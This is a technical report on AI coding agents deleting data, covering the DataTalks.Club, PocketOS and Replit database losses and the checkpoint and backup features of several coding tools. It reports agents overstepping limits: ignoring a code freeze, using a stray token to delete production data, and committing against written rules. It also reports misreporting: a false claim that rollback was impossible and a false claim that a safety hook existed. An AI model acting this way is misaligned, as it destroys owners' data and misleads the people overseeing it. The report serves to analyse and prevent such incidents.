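| Claude Code, mirror | Rebuild a test copy | Removing the old copy | A deletion script the agent wrote | No current remote copy | None reported |
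| Claude, Baude's files | Update page numbers | Unknown | Not stated | Dropbox's stored copies | Everything |
| Television season | None established; TV4 found no AI involvement | After editing, about a month before the premiere | Not stated | Raw footage | None of the edit |

Baude's case fits the mechanism only in part. He had no reason to think his syllabus was disposable, and he didn't save a copy first because nothing in the task suggested a deletion. In this respect, routine work may be more dangerous than cleanup, since a request to delete something at least gives a careful user a reason to check the backup. If no agent was involved in the case of the television season, it can't be used to test the mechanism at all.

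In two more cases, agents deleted files during cleanup that the users had not requested. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, the user had asked only for a copy of a Git repository. The agent ran cleanup commands, including a forced removal of a build folder, and the user lost hundreds of thousands of files across the drive. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it.

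Agents also delete files when the request doesn't mention cleanup, so a harness that saves a copy only when the request includes a word like "clean" will miss many of these deletions.

Agents run most of their deletion commands during cleanup, so even if they delete more files by mistake then, they may be no more careless than at other times.

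## Three production databases deleted at different points in a task

A production database holds the data of a running service, such as customers' accounts and orders. It is usually stored on a cloud provider's servers, where Git and the recycle bin can't restore it, so recovery depends on the provider's backups. Agents deleted the contents of three such databases between July 2025 and April 2026, and the owners described what happened in detail.

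Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while removing duplicate resources. A Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, while trying to fix a credential problem. The agent built into Replit, an online programming service, deleted the production database of an app for the SaaStr community during a declared freeze on changes. All three owners had reason to think their data was gone before they got it back.

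### DataTalks.Club: cleaning up duplicates

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards in a database on Amazon Web Services (AWS). He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources from written descriptions.

A Terraform configuration lists the resources that should exist, such as a database called `courses`. A separate state file records which real resource each entry refers to, such as a specific database in an AWS account. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the real resources match the configuration, and `terraform apply` carries them out. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file. Terraform normally shows what it is about to do and waits for the user to type "yes", but the `-auto-approve`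 option skips the confirmation.

The same command can therefore have very different results, depending on which state file is in the folder.

| State file in the folder | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Tries to create everything again | Deletes nothing |
| Lists only duplicates | Finishes or updates the duplicates | Deletes the duplicates |
| Lists the live system | Changes whatever differs from the configuration | Deletes the live system |

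Grigorev went through all three rows in about an hour. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, explains that he wanted to move a second website to AWS and run it on the course platform's private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, and he overruled it. His account gives this sequence:

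- **26 February 2026, about 10 p.m.** Claude Code runs Terraform on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file is still on his old one, so Terraform starts building the whole infrastructure again. He sees the long list of new resources and stops it, but some already exist.
- **Over the next hour.** He asks the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copies the Terraform folder from the old laptop, state file included, and points the agent to the archive so that it can compare the two sets of resources.
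- **About 11 p.m.** The agent unpacks the archive, which replaces the laptop's state file with the old one. It then writes, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." The command deletes the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers.
- **About midnight.** Grigorev finds no backups in his account. He upgrades his AWS support plan, which adds about 10% to his bill.
- **27 February, about 12:30 a.m.** AWS confirms that it still has a snapshot, which he cannot see.
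- **About 10 p.m.** The platform is back online. One table of course answers alone has 1,943,200 rows.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Grigorev, adds that he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. He had expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. Grigorev blames himself in both accounts, though they differ slightly on the final command. In the first, he saw it coming and didn't stop it. In the interview, he remembers agreeing that deleting everything at once made sense.

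Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but it didn't endanger the live system. If the laptop's own state file had stayed in place, `terraform destroy` would have removed only what Terraform had created that evening. The deletion became possible when the older, complete state file replaced it during the cleanup. That file presumably didn't list the duplicates, so the command may have deleted the live system and left some of the duplicates running.

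The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had the information to notice the swap. Terraform usually lists the resources it will destroy, which would have been another chance to catch the mistake, but Grigorev's timeline includes an auto-approved command.

### Why the backups went with the database

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed that day's backup, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened.

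His database ran on Amazon RDS, a service in which AWS manages the database software and takes the backups. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, but not snapshots taken manually. A customer can choose to keep the automated backups, but OpenFabr's reference for the Terraform settings lists immediate removal as the default. This presumably suits people who are finished with a database and don't want to pay to store its history. By default, then, the automated backups protect against a bad change inside the database but not against deletion of the database itself.

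The reference page describes deleted automated backups as unrecoverable. But in its general instructions for deleting a database, AWS advises anyone who deleted one by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev's experience fits this advice, but he couldn't know whether recovery would work, needed a more expensive support plan to open a technical ticket, and waited about a day.

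The 2 a.m. backup was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database. If AWS restored that backup, anything students submitted in those hours would be missing. Grigorev reports that all homework assignments were visible afterwards and doesn't mention any missing submissions.

### What Grigorev changed

His main change was to make copies that Terraform doesn't manage. A nightly job exports the latest backup to S3, AWS's file storage, with versioning on to keep earlier versions if someone deletes a file. Another `terraform destroy` wouldn't delete these copies, but an agent with full access to his AWS account still could.

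He also began testing the backups. At about 3 a.m., an automatic job builds a new database from the 2 a.m. backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second job runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The new database is stopped and kept until the next night's replacement is ready, so he always has one recently tested copy. The test would have caught an unreadable backup, but it wouldn't have shown that deleting the database also deletes its backups, because it never deletes the original.

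Grigorev turned on deletion protection for the database in AWS and a similar setting in Terraform, and moved the state file to S3, where any computer can use it. Sharing the state file prevents the duplicates from happening again. On its own, though, it would make `terraform destroy` more dangerous, because the file listing the live system would be available from every machine. He dealt with this by giving the new website its own Terraform project, as Claude had first suggested.

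In his first description of the deletion, he said he had also stopped letting agents run Terraform. He now reviews each plan and types the commands himself. He considered using separate AWS accounts for development and production, which would prevent an agent from accessing the live system at all, but told Rootly that he had kept one account because the extra work was too much for one person.

### PocketOS: a credential problem in a test environment

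Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, hosted its software on Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a version of the service for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.

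To do that, it needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and hadn't realized that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

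When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence, like the Antigravity agent's explanation of its checkout, but it is consistent with the task, since the staging job didn't require deleting live data.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. He restored the service from the newest backup he could use, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but his customers had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

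Railway's *Backups* documentation from shortly before the incident describes automatic copies of a volume on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. Railway kept daily copies for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Crane quotes another line from the documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that the backups were on the same volume as the data. They were lost with the database, however recent they were, so they weren't usable checkpoints for this kind of deletion.

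### How the lost data came back

Early coverage treated the loss as final. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the deletion had wiped out months of essential customer data, but Railway recovered the database within days. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware then reported the recovery too.

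The two accounts are compatible. Abdelwahab says that besides the backups customers schedule, Railway keeps "disaster backups" that customers don't manage, stored at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure. He also explains that the API request deleted the records of the scheduled backups along with the volume, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was therefore right that he had no backup newer than three months, although Railway had access to a more recent one.

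Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used or how old it was. PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup in the meantime, so someone presumably had to merge the new bookings with the recovered ones.

Another customer's experience suggests that nobody should have counted on this outcome. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer would have accepted any copy from Railway's infrastructure. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The reply didn't mention disaster backups, which may also have covered that volume.

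### Railway's changes to deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that would have solved the problem, but it applied only when someone clicked a button on the website. The API, which programs and agents use, bypassed it.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of the backups too. A worried customer, sungkhum, started the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where a reply on Railway's behalf confirmed the two-day grace period. Another user in the thread had already added a separate backup system to their project, which is still a good idea because the grace period eventually ends.

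Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete power. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the website didn't make this obvious. Apart from the permissions for third-party apps, the options he listed don't restrict a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, which was what Crane had wanted. A token limited to staging might still have prevented the loss.

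Railway now steers agents toward a separate connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool or find an old token on disk, as this one did.

### Replit: changes during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. On the ninth day, 18 July, he found that the agent had deleted the app's database. The data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025).

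Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, and had told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Tianzhou (2026) reports that at 4:26 a.m. the agent got empty results from some queries and ran `npm run db:push`, which deleted every table. A command with this name usually changes tables to match the definitions in the code. Tianzhou's company sells database controls for agents, so it benefits from such stories, but the command is consistent with the rest of the record.

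The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, a real freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture" at the time. The bigger technical problem was that previews, development and the live app all used one database, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Any experiment with the structure of the data was therefore run on the live data.

The Stack was less sympathetic, pointing out that Lemkin never published his full prompts and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project. Tianzhou also notes that the app wasn't in commercial use yet. The missing prompts make it harder to judge how clear the freeze was, but they don't affect the basic facts, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

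### The rollback that the agent ruled out

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway and wrote on 19 July, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but Lemkin's own post and Masad's description of a "one-click restore" suggest that he used Replit's built-in rollback.

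Soto (2025) had explained the feature two months earlier in *Replit App History*. Replit's databases ran on Neon, a service that keeps old data when something changes, typically for up to seven days. Each Replit checkpoint corresponds to a moment in that history. To roll back, Neon creates a branch, a version of the database as it stood at that moment, and Replit puts it in place of the current one. Dropping the tables changed the current version but left the history intact.

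SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The answer could itself have caused data loss, because the history covered about seven days. An owner who believed the agent and started again from scratch might not have discovered the error until the old data had expired. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

None of the accounts includes the age of the checkpoint he restored. Replit says its agent creates checkpoints after it completes a feature, at major milestones, after testing and before it tries to fix a critical problem. Most of these moments come after successful work. If the agent makes an unplanned change between checkpoints, the owner can restore only the state saved at the last one, unless the agent treats the change as a critical fix and saves first.

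### Replit's separate databases and snapshots

By 24 July, Replit had a test version of separate development and production databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now edit the development database but can't modify production. It reads live data through a replica, which is a read-only copy. This restriction protects production data much more reliably than an instruction in capital letters. It applies to databases that Replit manages, so an app that connects to an outside database with a stored password may not have the same protection.

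Changes to the structure of the data can still reach production when the owner publishes a new version. If the agent removed a column in development, publishing also removes it from the live database. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a test run on a copy of production, and waits for the owner's approval. If a column was renamed, Replit drops its data unless the owner confirms that the change is a rename. The risk has moved from the agent's working session to publication, when a person is at least present.

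Replit also changed checkpoint rollback, which now restores the code and the development database but never touches production. For live data, Replit keeps a continuous history, and the owner can restore the database to any second of the past seven days. The owner can shorten this window to six hours, extend it to 28 days on some plans, or disable it. The owner can't move forward again after a restore, so choosing the wrong time also destroys data. Owners on paid plans can add a daily backup, but Replit skips it while a database is archived for lack of use.

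### The three incidents compared

| Case | Task | Point in the workflow | Command | Newest surviving copy | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataTalks.Club | Move another website to AWS | Cleanup of duplicate resources | `terraform destroy` | A snapshot that only AWS could see, perhaps 21 hours old | The database, after about a day |
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | Fixing a credential problem | `volumeDelete`, through Railway's API | A copy held by Railway, age not stated; the owner's was three months old | All data, according to Railway |
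| Replit and SaaStr | Build an app | Code freeze, after empty query results | `npm run db:push` | Replit's database history | The database, through rollback |

### Three safeguards before deletion

Cloud services have several ways to make deletion less final. They work at different moments, and no single one would have helped in all three cases.

**Deletion protection** is a setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. AWS introduced it for RDS in 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies in the web console, the command-line tool and the API, so an agent can't avoid it by switching between them.

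Deletion protection would have stopped the deletion of Grigorev's database, though `terraform destroy` could still have removed other parts of the platform. He or the agent would also have learned from the refusal that the target was a protected database and not a new duplicate. But the setting is off by default, according to OpenFabr's reference, and he hadn't enabled it. Anyone allowed to change the database's settings can disable it with one command. Terraform's version, `prevent_destroy`, is a line in the configuration that an agent with access to the files can delete.

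The extra step helps less if the agent tries to get around a refusal, as GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally did in OpenAI's test. The protection is much stronger if the agent's credentials don't let it change the setting.

**A final snapshot** is a copy that the service makes as part of the deletion. RDS takes one by default and doesn't remove the database until the snapshot is complete. The snapshot doesn't prevent an outage, but it reduces the unprotected interval to almost nothing, whenever the deletion happens. Grigorev would have had a copy from about 11 p.m. instead of 2 a.m., visible in his own account.

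AWS told him that the request was to delete everything, so he either hadn't asked for a final snapshot or had switched it off. In Terraform, the setting `skip_final_snapshot = true` turns the snapshot off, and Fluid Attacks' *Lack of protection against deletion* lists it as a security weakness. People usually write that line when they set up a database, perhaps because it makes test systems easier to remove, so the decision not to save a copy can be years old when an agent runs the deletion. AWS also doesn't allow a final snapshot in one case, when the database has already failed.

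Keeping the automated backups is a weaker alternative. After the deletion, the backups still expire on their old schedule until none are left, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. AWS strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well.

**Delayed deletion** hides the data first and erases it later. Railway keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. AWS support mentions a period with a similar effect, but it isn't guaranteed. Delayed deletion would have let Crane undo the mistake within minutes, and it was already available in Railway's dashboard.

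Railway doesn't describe a way to switch off its 48-hour delay, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it unintentionally by using the API. The delay can also end before anyone notices a deletion. Crane noticed at once, but if an agent deleted a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would be over by Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned to work.

| Safeguard | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Replit and SaaStr | How it can fail or be switched off |
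| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion protection | Would have kept the database | Would have helped, but neither side mentions such a setting | No help | Anyone with permission can change the setting |
| Final snapshot | Would have left a copy minutes old | Would have helped if stored off the volume | No help | An option set in advance, such as `skip_final_snapshot` |
| Delayed deletion | AWS's retained copy had a similar effect | Would have allowed an immediate undo | No help | A route that bypasses it, or a late discovery |

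The Replit column has no successes because the agent never deleted the database itself. It dropped the tables inside, which the cloud service treats as ordinary use. Recovering from such a change requires a history of the database's contents. But a history stored as part of the database can be deleted along with it, as Grigorev's automated backups were. A live database therefore needs both a detailed history and a separate copy that remains if the database is deleted.

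### When the deletions happened

Only the DataTalks.Club deletion happened during cleanup. The PocketOS agent was doing routine test work, and Replit's agent wasn't supposed to be changing anything. A rule that required approval or a snapshot only for cleanup tasks would have missed two of the three deletions.

In all three cases, the agent also took the destructive step after something had gone wrong. Claude Code turned to `terraform destroy` when it couldn't remove the duplicates individually, the Cursor agent had hit a credential error, and Replit's agent had received empty query results. This resembles the Git cases in which agents discarded work while backing out of a failed attempt. The pattern is only suggestive, because agents run into errors all the time and almost never delete a database when they do, and because the explanation in the Replit case comes largely from the agent itself.

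The location of the backups mattered far more than the hour of the deletion. If Grigorev's agent had run the same command at 3 a.m., an hour after the nightly backup, the newest backup would have been one hour old instead of 21, but AWS would still have removed it from his account. Without the copy that AWS still held, he would have faced losing two and a half years of data in either case. At PocketOS, more frequent backups on the same volume would not have helped, but one daily copy elsewhere would have reduced the unprotected data from three months' worth to a day's at most.

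For Lemkin, a usable copy existed all along, and the danger was that he would believe the agent and not look for it.

The unusual publicity around these incidents may have helped the owners. Crane's post reached Railway's chief executive, and Replit's chief executive replied to Lemkin's. Grigorev could pay for faster support. Eleven days before Crane, another Railway customer had asked about a deleted volume and was told that the deletion was permanent.

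## Automatic saves in coding tools and version control

AWS and Railway could restore deleted databases because each company still had a copy on its own servers. A developer's laptop has no second copy by default, so one has to come from the coding tool, version control or a backup program. Most coding tools now save some files automatically, but they differ in when they save and which files they include, and users may discover the gaps only after losing data.

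### Checkpoints in six coding tools

Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code save individual files that the agent changes. Anthropic ties each checkpoint in Claude Code to a user prompt. VS Code takes a snapshot of "affected workspace files" before it processes each request, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. Cursor saves before "significant changes". Its agent documentation, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied in June, doesn't define the term.

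Gemini CLI and the open-source agent Cline save the whole project instead. Both use a shadow Git repository, a second repository stored outside the project, so the saves don't appear in the project's own history. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI takes a snapshot each time the user approves a built-in tool that changes files, such as `write_file`. Cline saves after every tool use, including shell commands.

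| Tool | What triggers a save | Where the copy is | Which files | How long it lasts | Shell changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Every user prompt | Local; folder not named | Files that its editing tools changed in the session | 100 most recent checkpoints, for about 30 days after the session's last save | Not captured |
| Gemini CLI (off by default) | Approval of a built-in tool that changes files | `~/.gemini/history` | Whole project | Not stated | Not a documented trigger, but each snapshot includes their earlier results |
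| Cursor | "Significant changes" by the agent | Local, in Cursor's application data | Files modified by the agent | Until automatic cleanup, or until the user deletes the chat | Not captured |
| Cline | Every tool use | Shadow repository; folder not named | Project files, including untracked ones | Persists across editor sessions; no limit stated | Captured |
| Codex CLI | No finished undo feature as of April 2026 | – | – | – | – |
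| VS Code Copilot | Every request | Not stated | Affected files in the workspace | Not stated | Not reversed |

Besides changes made by shell commands, Claude Code's checkpoints usually miss edits by helper agents, so they would mostly not cover a mishap like Prejsnar's. Restoring a checkpoint also skips files that are symbolic or hard links. Anthropic's software kit for developers building their own agents offers similar coverage. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists three tools whose changes the kit tracks, all for writing or editing files.

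Codex used to have an undo feature. The code change *feat: git tooling for undo* introduced what OpenAI called ghost commits. Codex wrote a commit that no branch pointed to, stored its identifier, and could later restore files from it. Restoring did not affect untracked or ignored files unless Codex had been told to include them. OpenAI's documentation listed the feature as experimental and on by default until *chore: drop undo from the docs* removed the entry.

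Vaughan (2026) writes in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, a practitioner's guide from April, that the `/undo` command caused more problems than it solved. By then OpenAI had removed it, and a proposal for a replacement called `/rewind` had 92 votes. In August, Vaughan (2026) still found meaningful gaps in Codex's error recovery.

An agent has two histories, the files and the conversation. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the agent may build on them. Claude Code and Cline let the user restore either history or both. Gemini CLI restores both and then proposes the original tool call again, so the user can approve, change or ignore it.

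### One edit and one deletion

At five o'clock, the developer of the website project asks an agent to speed up the search page. `search.py` contains a day of uncommitted edits, and `synonyms.txt` is a hand-typed list that nobody has added to Git. The agent rewrites a function in `search.py` with its built-in editor. It then mistakes `synonyms.txt` for a leftover file and runs `rm synonyms.txt` in the shell.

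| Tool | Can it restore `search.py` as of five o'clock? | Can it restore `synonyms.txt`? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Cursor or VS Code Copilot | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI with checkpointing on | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Yes, if an earlier step left a checkpoint | Yes |
| Codex, or Gemini CLI with default settings | No, only yesterday's version from Git | No |

Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code have no copy of the list because the agent never edited it with their tools. Gemini CLI has one because it took a snapshot of the whole project just before the agent edited `search.py`, which was before it deleted the list. If the agent had deleted the list first, there might have been no earlier snapshot, and the next one would not have included the list.

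Cline saved the project right after the edit, so it has the list too. It can lose whatever the developer types between two of the agent's steps. If the developer adds ten synonyms after the edit and the agent then deletes the file, the last checkpoint has the list without those ten.

Saving once per prompt also misses files that the agent creates and deletes before the next prompt. Suppose the agent works for three hours on the five o'clock request. It creates `ranking.py` with its editor, then deletes it through the shell while tidying up at eight. Rewinding Claude Code to the last prompt takes the project back to five o'clock, when `ranking.py` didn't exist. Cline would have a copy from the last step before the deletion.

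Agents tend to tidy up at the end of a request, when a per-prompt checkpoint is oldest. The agent's own work has therefore gone longest without a checkpoint at one of the times when destructive steps are suspected to be more likely. A user can shorten this interval by splitting a long request into several prompts.

### When the checkpoints fail

A checkpoint can also be damaged, unreachable or lost with the files it was supposed to protect. In R219, one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Cursor's agent deleted many project files and then crashed, which destroyed the chat history and the checkpoints needed for recovery. According to a reply in the forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*, deleting a chat in Cursor also deletes its checkpoints. Checkpoints normally survive a restart of the editor.

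In R104, a damaged shadow repository disabled Cline's restore function in every project on the machine, with no way to repair it. Besides storing each project's checkpoints separately, the harness has to detect a damaged repository, set it aside and continue with the others.

R109 concerns how shadow repositories save projects that contain other repositories. When Git finds a folder with its own `.git` inside a project, it records a link to that folder's current commit instead of saving the files. Cline avoided this by temporarily renaming `.git` to `.git_disabled`. If it was interrupted before restoring the name, the project appeared to have no history. Roo Code, a related coding agent, documents the same kind of renaming for nested repositories.

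The history in R109 should still have been in the renamed folder, so changing the name back may have been enough to recover it. Deleting the folder first, as Gemini CLI did with `.git.bak`, would prevent this.

In R148, a user asked Codex to read a folder, and Codex overwrote a research document with summaries. The undo feature didn't work. Zhong and colleagues don't give the reason, but Git may never have tracked the document, which would explain the failure because restoring a ghost commit didn't change untracked files.

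Sometimes a saved copy exists but the user can't get to it. Michael_Herr reports in *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk* that a single session of Cursor 3.12 left about 69 checkpoint folders, but the button for restoring them was often missing. The agent recovered files by manually copying them out of those folders. Cursor's support staff suggested scrolling up through the whole chat or sending a short message to make the button reappear.

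The problem persisted in version 3.15.6. In *"Restore checkpoint" missing*, staff confirmed to CK24 that the option often fails to appear in long or reopened chats. They also recommended the editor's local file history, which works independently of checkpoints. Lost work may still be on the disk, so it makes sense to search there before rewriting it.

### Restoring as a destructive step

Restoring a checkpoint overwrites the current files, so it can also lose data. In the Cursor thread *Lost dozens of files*, an agent had moved all of an app's code to another folder with a shell command, which broke the app. When the user restored an earlier checkpoint, Cursor deleted the files from the new folder but didn't put them back in the old one.

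A plausible explanation is that Cursor treated the moved files as new ones that hadn't existed at the checkpoint, and had no copies of the originals because a shell command had moved them. The user couldn't recover the files from the editor's Timeline either, because it covered only files that someone had opened.

In *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects* (June 2026), a user reports that restoring an old task's checkpoint immediately deleted files unrelated to that task. Git's log recorded no reset or checkout at the time. The committed versions were still in the repository, but any edits since the last commit could have been lost. R224 describes repeated deletions by Cursor's editing and checkpoint tools over six months.

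Cline version 3.20.0 had a similar fault. It deleted recently edited files when a user cancelled a task (R102) or when a task finished (R105), because the code for reverting changes lacked a check.

Users can't always find out in advance what a restore will overwrite. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, a terminal program separate from Copilot in VS Code, contains two incompatible descriptions of a restore. According to the main text, it reverts only the files that Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. But according to a warning on the same page, it reverts the entire workspace, including the user's manual edits and the results of shell commands, and deletes any new files.

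The warning is probably left over from an earlier version. In June 2026, GitHub described a version of Copilot CLI that took a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt, which fits the warning much better. Until GitHub corrects the page, it is safer to copy the project folder before restoring anything. This is also safer with the other tools, because a copy makes the restore reversible.

### Aider's commits and Jujutsu's working copy

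Some tools save work automatically through version control. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs in the terminal, commits to the project's own Git repository. In releases up to 2025, by default, it committed any uncommitted changes in a file before editing the file, then committed its own edit separately. The `/undo` command removed Aider's last commit.

In the website project, Aider would commit the developer's day of work on `search.py` before editing the file. The unprotected interval for that file would drop to zero just before the edit, even if the developer forgot to commit. The developer's work and Aider's edit would be in separate commits, so an agent could later undo its own changes without guessing which ones they were.

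But Aider saves only the files it is about to edit, so `synonyms.txt` would remain untracked and a shell command could still delete it. Aider asks the user before running the shell commands it suggests, which helps if the user notices what the command will delete.

Jujutsu is a version control system that can store its history in a Git repository. It has no staging area and treats the project folder as a commit that it keeps updating. Almost every `jj` command, even `jj status`, first records the current files. By default, this includes new files that nobody has added, but not ignored ones.

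Jujutsu also keeps an operation log, which lists every change to the repository, including these automatic recordings. Suppose the developer runs `jj status` at two o'clock and the agent deletes `synonyms.txt` at four. The next `jj` command records the project without the file. The developer can still find the two o'clock version with `jj evolog`, which shows earlier states of the current commit, and copy the file from it. Alternatively, the developer can use `jj op restore` to return the whole repository to its state at an earlier operation.

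By default, Jujutsu records changes to a folder only when a `jj` command runs. If the last `jj` command ran at two o'clock and an agent deletes a file with `rm` at four, anything added to the file in between is lost. An agent that runs `jj status` every few minutes limits the loss to the last few minutes of changes. If the agent uses only Git commands in the same folder, Jujutsu records nothing, and `git reset --hard` discards everything since the last recording.

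### Separate worktrees

The command `git worktree add ../search-agent -b search-agent` gives an agent its own worktree on a new branch. The new folder contains only the committed files. The developer's edits to `search.py`, the list and `.env` stay in the original folder, where a hard reset or `git clean` in the new folder doesn't affect them.

The drawback of that separation is that the agent starts from yesterday's `search.py`. If it needs today's edits, the developer has to commit them first, which also protects them. The agent may also need `.env`, since the tests won't run without the passwords in it. Copying the file is safer than linking to it, because an agent that writes through a link changes the original.

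Worktrees don't restrict what the agent can access. It can still reach the original folder by its full path, and all worktrees of a repository share one list of stashes. An agent that runs `git stash clear` in its own worktree therefore drops the stashed work from all of them. Uncommitted files in the new folder are no better protected than they would be elsewhere.

Removing worktrees can also delete data outside them. In R98, Claude Code was deleting worktrees of a project that used the package manager pnpm when it followed directory junctions out of them and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders. Git's own command for removing worktrees is better than a general deletion command, though checking for junctions first is still wise.

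### Saving just before a risky command

Worktrees and per-prompt checkpoints are in place long before a deletion. A hook that runs before a tool call can save the project at the last moment, instead of only blocking the command. The script below is one way to do that with ordinary Git commands. It assumes that the project has at least one commit and that the hook runs in the project's top folder.

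```
export GIT_INDEX_FILE="$(mktemp -u)"
git read-tree HEAD
git add -A
tree=$(git write-tree)
save=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD -m "before agent command")
git update-ref "refs/agent-saves/$(date +%s)" "$save"
```

The first line gives Git a temporary staging area, which leaves the user's real one unchanged. The next two lines load the last commit into it, then add the current files, including untracked ones. The script turns the result into a commit and stores it under a name outside the normal list of branches. The project folder doesn't change, and Git's periodic cleanup won't remove the save as long as that name exists.

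An automatic save at the wrong time would have missed the bibliography entries that Cursor's agent discarded with `git restore`. Aider would have saved them only if it had been about to edit that file, and Jujutsu only if someone had run a `jj` command after the user typed them. A hook that ran this script before the `git restore` would have saved every entry on the disk.

Some agents have this kind of save built in. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says its Hermes Agent can take a snapshot before destructive operations, including `rm` and the Git commands `reset`, `clean` and `checkout`. According to Docker's *Snapshots*, Docker Agent also uses hooks, but it saves at the start and end of each turn and at the end of the session. Like a per-prompt checkpoint, this saves nothing partway through a long turn.

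A hook that looks for dangerous commands catches only the ones it is written to recognize. If it looks for `rm`, it would miss a deletion through Python like the one in R132. Saving before every shell command avoids this problem but takes longer in a large project.

The hook also has to stop the command if the save fails, for example because the disk is full. Claude Code blocks a tool call when the hook exits with code 2 but lets it proceed after most other errors, so a script that crashes can let the deletion go ahead without a copy. The script above would need an extra line for each step that can fail, so that it exits with code 2.

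Users should test the hook themselves by deleting an unimportant file and restoring it, rather than rely on the agent's word. In R87, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard` twice on startup, destroying unpushed commits and uncommitted work, and falsely claimed that a safety hook had existed.

### Cluttered history

One objection to automatic commits is that they fill a project's history with half-finished states. Reviewers then have to read them, and a search for the change that introduced a bug can land on versions that never worked. Some users don't want agents to commit at all. In R18, Claude Code broke a written rule against committing, and in R19 it kept committing and pushing without permission after the user corrected it.

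Developers can combine Aider's small commits into one before sharing them. Jujutsu keeps updating the same commit, so its automatic saves don't pile up in the visible history. Shadow repositories leave the project's own history unchanged, so an instruction not to commit should not be a reason to turn off automatic saves.

### Secrets and large files

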